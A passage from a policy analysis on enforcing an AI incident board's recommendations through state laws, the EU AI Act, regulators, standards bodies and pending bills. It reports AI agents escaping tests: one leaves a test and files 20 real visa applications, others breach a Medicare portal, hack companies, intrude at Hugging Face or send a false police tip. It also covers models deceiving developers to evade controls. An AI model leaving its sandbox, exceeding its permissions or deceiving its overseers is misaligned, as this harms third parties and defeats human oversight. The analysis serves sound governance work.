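California's AI safety law, SB 53, has a similar effect. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The attorney general cannot write monitoring into the framework, but if a developer adds it in response to the board, the attorney general can enforce that commitment until the developer changes the framework. The developer can make that change as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

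The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have unusual power over OpenAI, because they supervise the nonprofit foundation that controls it. Before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025, it agreed that a committee of the foundation's board could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. An AI board could send its recommendation to that committee, which has a power that no federal agency has, though only over OpenAI.

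If a developer refused a recommendation, the board would mostly have to wait for something else to go wrong. It could publish the refusal and keep the recommendation open, and the developer's lawyers and insurers might worry about having the refusal on record.

### Near misses at every developer

A recommendation to all frontier developers needs someone with the power to make all of them follow it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes by AI agents, so the duty comes mainly from state laws. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, set a usual deadline of 72 hours.

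All three laws use essentially the same definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the definition, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI.

Under California's law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning an event such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An agent can therefore break into a company's systems and read private data without meeting any of these conditions.

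A near miss is even further from the threshold, so the board would have to ask the legislatures to amend their laws. New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and the board could instead ask that office to write one covering near misses. A developer could then challenge the rule in court, arguing that it widens the act's definition.

Federal agencies have asked for the same thing without requiring it. On October 16, 2026, NIST's AI center, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting down unwanted activity, and one is to notify the government.

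The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. The definition excludes an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions. A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target rather than the source of the trouble. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates this with a case in which nobody had hacked anything. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model left the test, found the real form on a State Department website, and submitted 20 incomplete applications over several months. The department processed none of them.

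The agencies also define near misses as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and they offer channels for reporting them. A board could borrow this definition. Without one, each company would decide for itself which events were close enough to count.

The White House is building a second channel through its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The charter it adopted at a meeting on October 15 gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the task force, is designing the system developers will use to report breaches,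 hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, although the task force's leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

The administration has since changed its mind about how to get reports. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected shielding AI companies from liability, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October the administration was still relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety (Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, because the threat of action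 might discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, citing an unnamed official).

The FAA has long offered American pilots a similar bargain. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty. NASA has no power over pilots' licenses and removes their names from the reports. The AI version doesn't separate collecting reports from enforcement in this way, because Ferguson helps lead the task force that wants the reports and also runs the FTC's investigation of the companies. Limits on regulatory action also would not stop private lawsuits, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff could learn from a candid report what the company knew and when.

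Recent cases suggest that a voluntary system misses a lot. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not notice until late September. A 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would not have produced a report any earlier than that, so better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

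### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

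For the recommendation on monitoring, this is the closest thing to what the FAA did with the Otter. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information and test a model, using independent experts if it wishes. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about an EU-wide risk, it can ask the provider to take specific measures and fine the provider if it does not comply. The provider can also offer commitments in discussions with the Commission, which can make them binding. Voluntary promises like those OpenAI published in August could become enforceable this way without a judge first finding that OpenAI broke the law.

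The weak point is testing before release. The Act exempts research and development on models not yet on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this covers internal tests. The exemption might then cover the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could answer that a provider must manage the risks of its models throughout their development, but nobody has yet tested the argument in court.

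Requiring providers to report near misses would probably take an amendment to the Act. Providers must already report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the definition covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but Fischer and Presta note that it may not have been obliged to, since the intrusion arguably caused none of those harms. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

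Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began examining the case. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. As a regulator's investigations, these would establish whether the companies broke the law. An accident investigator would also ask whether the law was adequate and whether the AI Office had missed a warning.

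The EU's reporting rules do not require anyone outside the company to investigate an incident. According to GovAI, they also do not require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An AI board could send the panel its findings, but an American board would have no right to a reply.

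### Medical devices and cars

The recipients of the recommendation on devices and cars are the best equipped to act. The FDA reviews many medical devices before anyone can sell them, inspects manufacturers, and can order a recall. It also already collects reports of some near misses, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

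Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. But it can require companies to answer specific questions, and since 2021 it has used that power to collect reports of crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. It could ask every carmaker whether any of its products use the model that escaped, and order a recall if it found a safety defect.

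The board would have to say exactly what to look for. A search for "the same fault" would make little sense for a device that reads X-rays, because most AI models in medical devices are narrow ones that analyze images or signals and cannot set out to evade a restriction. The danger is more plausible in a hospital assistant or a car's voice assistant that is built on a general-purpose model and connected to other systems. A useful recommendation would ask the FDA and NHTSA to find products that contain the model or a closely related one, and to have manufacturers test whether it exceeds its permissions when a task is impossible.

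The FDA can make a device manufacturer fix its product, and NHTSA can make a carmaker do the same, but neither agency has power over the whole supply chain. The flaw may be in a model that both manufacturers rent from one developer. Each manufacturer could add safeguards, switch to another model or remove the feature, but the developer could still leave the model unchanged for its other customers.

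An AI board would also lack the NTSB's right to a reply. The Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but that duty doesn't extend to other boards, and the FDA belongs to a different department. If either agency declined to act, the board could publish the refusal or go to Congress, but without a duty to reply, the agency might not send a refusal at all.

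In the EU, national authorities oversee medical devices and approve types of car before sale, and they can have dangerous products withdrawn. The board would write to authorities in up to 27 countries, most of which would have had no part in the investigation.

### Standards bodies as addressees

A standards body could spread the board's recommendation to developers the board had never investigated. NIST is the obvious place to start. Its October practices already include monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work, so the board could ask it to specify that monitoring should cover every test run. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and lists an update of NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as a next step.

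NIST would probably respond, because writing guidance is its job and the change would require little of it. But a developer could ignore the guidance. As with the code on gas pipes, a legislature, a large customer or an insurer would have to make it binding.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works more slowly, but its standards reach further. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems, and companies can hire auditors to certify that they comply. The standard covers every kind of organization that makes or uses AI, so a detailed rule about containing agents would fit poorly there. National standards bodies vote on ISO's texts, and a new standard typically takes about three years.

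An ISO standard can become binding if a regulator writes it into its rules. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical device manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. But the FDA adopted the 2016 edition, so if a board persuaded ISO to improve the standard, American manufacturers would not have to follow the new version until the FDA changed its rules.

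European standards have a more direct link to the law. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to accompany the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. If the European Commission accepts one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. That would help with AI in medical devices. For the most powerful models, the Commission relies for now on a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has declined to sign. The board could ask the AI Office to cover near misses when it revises the code.

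The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so it could start a private exchange of near-miss reports sooner than any legislature could require one. It cannot punish a member that fails to report a near miss, and outsiders would not know about the failure. Developers outside the association, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, would have no reason to take part.

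A stronger industry body has been under discussion since July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published an essay about it. The White House may support the idea. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton might allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

An industry's own organization can enforce rules on its members. American stockbrokers must generally belong to FINRA, a private organization that writes rules for them, subject to a federal regulator's approval, and can fine or expel them. If an AI organization worked like this, the board could address the common elements of all three recommendations, such as the design of tests and the reporting of escapes, to a single body. But FINRA's power depends on a law that bars brokers from doing business if they leave. Without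 such a law, an AI developer that disliked a recommendation could leave the organization.

Membership alone would also give the largest developers a say in rules for their competitors, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down or restrict a product may face antitrust questions. Both are reasons to have a government agency approve the rules.

### What the bills and proposals would add

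The most developed bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with bipartisan support on July 23, 2026. As introduced, it would require anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers don't have to involve an injury: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, and loss of control of a model. An escape like the one in OpenAI's tests would probably count as loss of control, though some near misses might not.

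The bill is weaker on finding out why an incident happened. The department could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, and a report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualified, and whether the model was in internal use. Larger developers would have an annual independent audit. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed organization for continuing assessment. Those auditors could check whether a developer had fixed a problem if the board's recommendation were part of what they audited.

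The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day. This power is too drastic for most recommendations. A developer's refusal to monitor some of its test runs would be unlikely to meet that standard, and the bill provides no lesser order for smaller problems.

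It would also override parts of the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. This might improve the reporting of near misses, because its reporting triggers are broader than California's. But it could weaken monitoring if Congress replaced SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework with something harder to enforce.

GovAI pays more attention to what happens after an investigation. Its September brief recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of those that are serious enough. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent back to them. They would then have to draw up plans to fix their failures, and someone would check that they made the changes and shared the lessons across the industry.

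That sequence would let investigators judge the planned fixes, which they could not do in OpenAI's case. The developer would write its own plan rather than have to obey the investigators, so it could choose a cheaper remedy than they had in mind, as the Otter's manufacturer did with the lock ring. It matters who could reject a plan that was too weak, because if nobody could, the developer would have little more than a duty to reply.

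GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbors, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they reported early and candidly. A safe harbor could also require companies to carry out their planned fixes, which would give them a reason to finish the work after filing the report.

In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The paper argues for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, combined with compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The combination would help a board choose its cases, which the Cyber Safety Review Board could not do, but the board would still need someone to act on its findings.

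Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the government more power than any of these plans would. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government authority to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators could check the monitoring of test runs month after month, and an agency with the power to stop training could act if a developer refused to comply. But the plan is mainly about preventing disasters, and the agency would itself need an outside investigator if something went wrong after it had given approval.

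Senator Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act would each create a board that could make the three recommendations. Neither would make the board a regulator, so the routes for getting them carried out would stay much the same unless Congress also passed a law like the FRONTIER Act.

Other lawmakers want to give courts a larger role. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day. The FRONTIER Act and the two bills for a board will each expire if Congress does not pass them by early January.

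Congress could improve any of these proposals with a short amendment requiring the FDA, NHTSA, the FTC and the Commerce Department to answer an AI board within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB. The amendment could extend this duty to developers, as Dutch and English law do to private companies. It could also copy the Dutch rule that a minister must consider further measures after a company replies. In the monitoring example, an official would then have to decide publicly whether a refusal was acceptable, even if the official could do nothing more than ask Congress for a new power.

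### Objections

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that leading developers will help write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Compulsory audits, permanent evaluators and a licensing office would be easier for Anthropic to bear than for a startup.

This objection is stronger against licensing than against investigation. A board with no power to approve products cannot sell or withhold approval, and it would mostly investigate companies whose models had caused trouble. Its findings could even hurt the incumbents, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings hurt Microsoft. But recommendations can become rules, and a rule such as "monitor all test runs" would cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. Limiting compulsory measures to the largest developers would help,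 though a small developer could also produce a dangerous agent.

Capture can happen inside the board too. The people who best understand how agents escape mostly work for the developers or hope to. The NTSB deals with a similar problem by letting manufacturers and airlines supply facts and technical help while its own staff write the analysis. An AI board could do the same, and bar its investigators from owning shares in the companies or joining them for a period after they leave the board. It would have to pay well to hire people on those terms.

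Another objection to an AI board is its cost. The Chemical Safety Board operates on $14 million a year, and the NTSB costs roughly ten times as much. An AI board that took on a few cases a year might cost closer to $14 million, although it would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing. Both budgets are small compared with what frontier developers spend, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced provides no money even for its own reporting office.

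The more serious cost falls on whoever has to carry out the recommendations. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, needs extra computing. The FAA has to weigh such costs before it writes a rule, but a board does not, so it may recommend too much. Without a regulator in between, the developer alone decides whether a recommendation is worth its cost, and it saves money by refusing. If the board published a rough cost estimate with each recommendation, a refusal would be easier to judge.

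A developer could retire a model before an AI board published its final report, which would make some findings useless. Others would remain useful because companies reuse tests, permissions and monitoring systems from one model to the next. The board could also issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did with the Otter.

Secrecy is harder to answer. A precise account of how an agent got out could help other developers fix the same vulnerability, but it could also help a hacker exploit it. Anthropic cited a similar concern when it refused to release an unredacted METR report. A board could send the sensitive details privately to developers and regulators, publish the rest, and say what it had withheld. Outsiders would then know that the recommendation existed and whether the developer had accepted it, but they would still need an inspector to check whether the developer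 was really monitoring its test runs.
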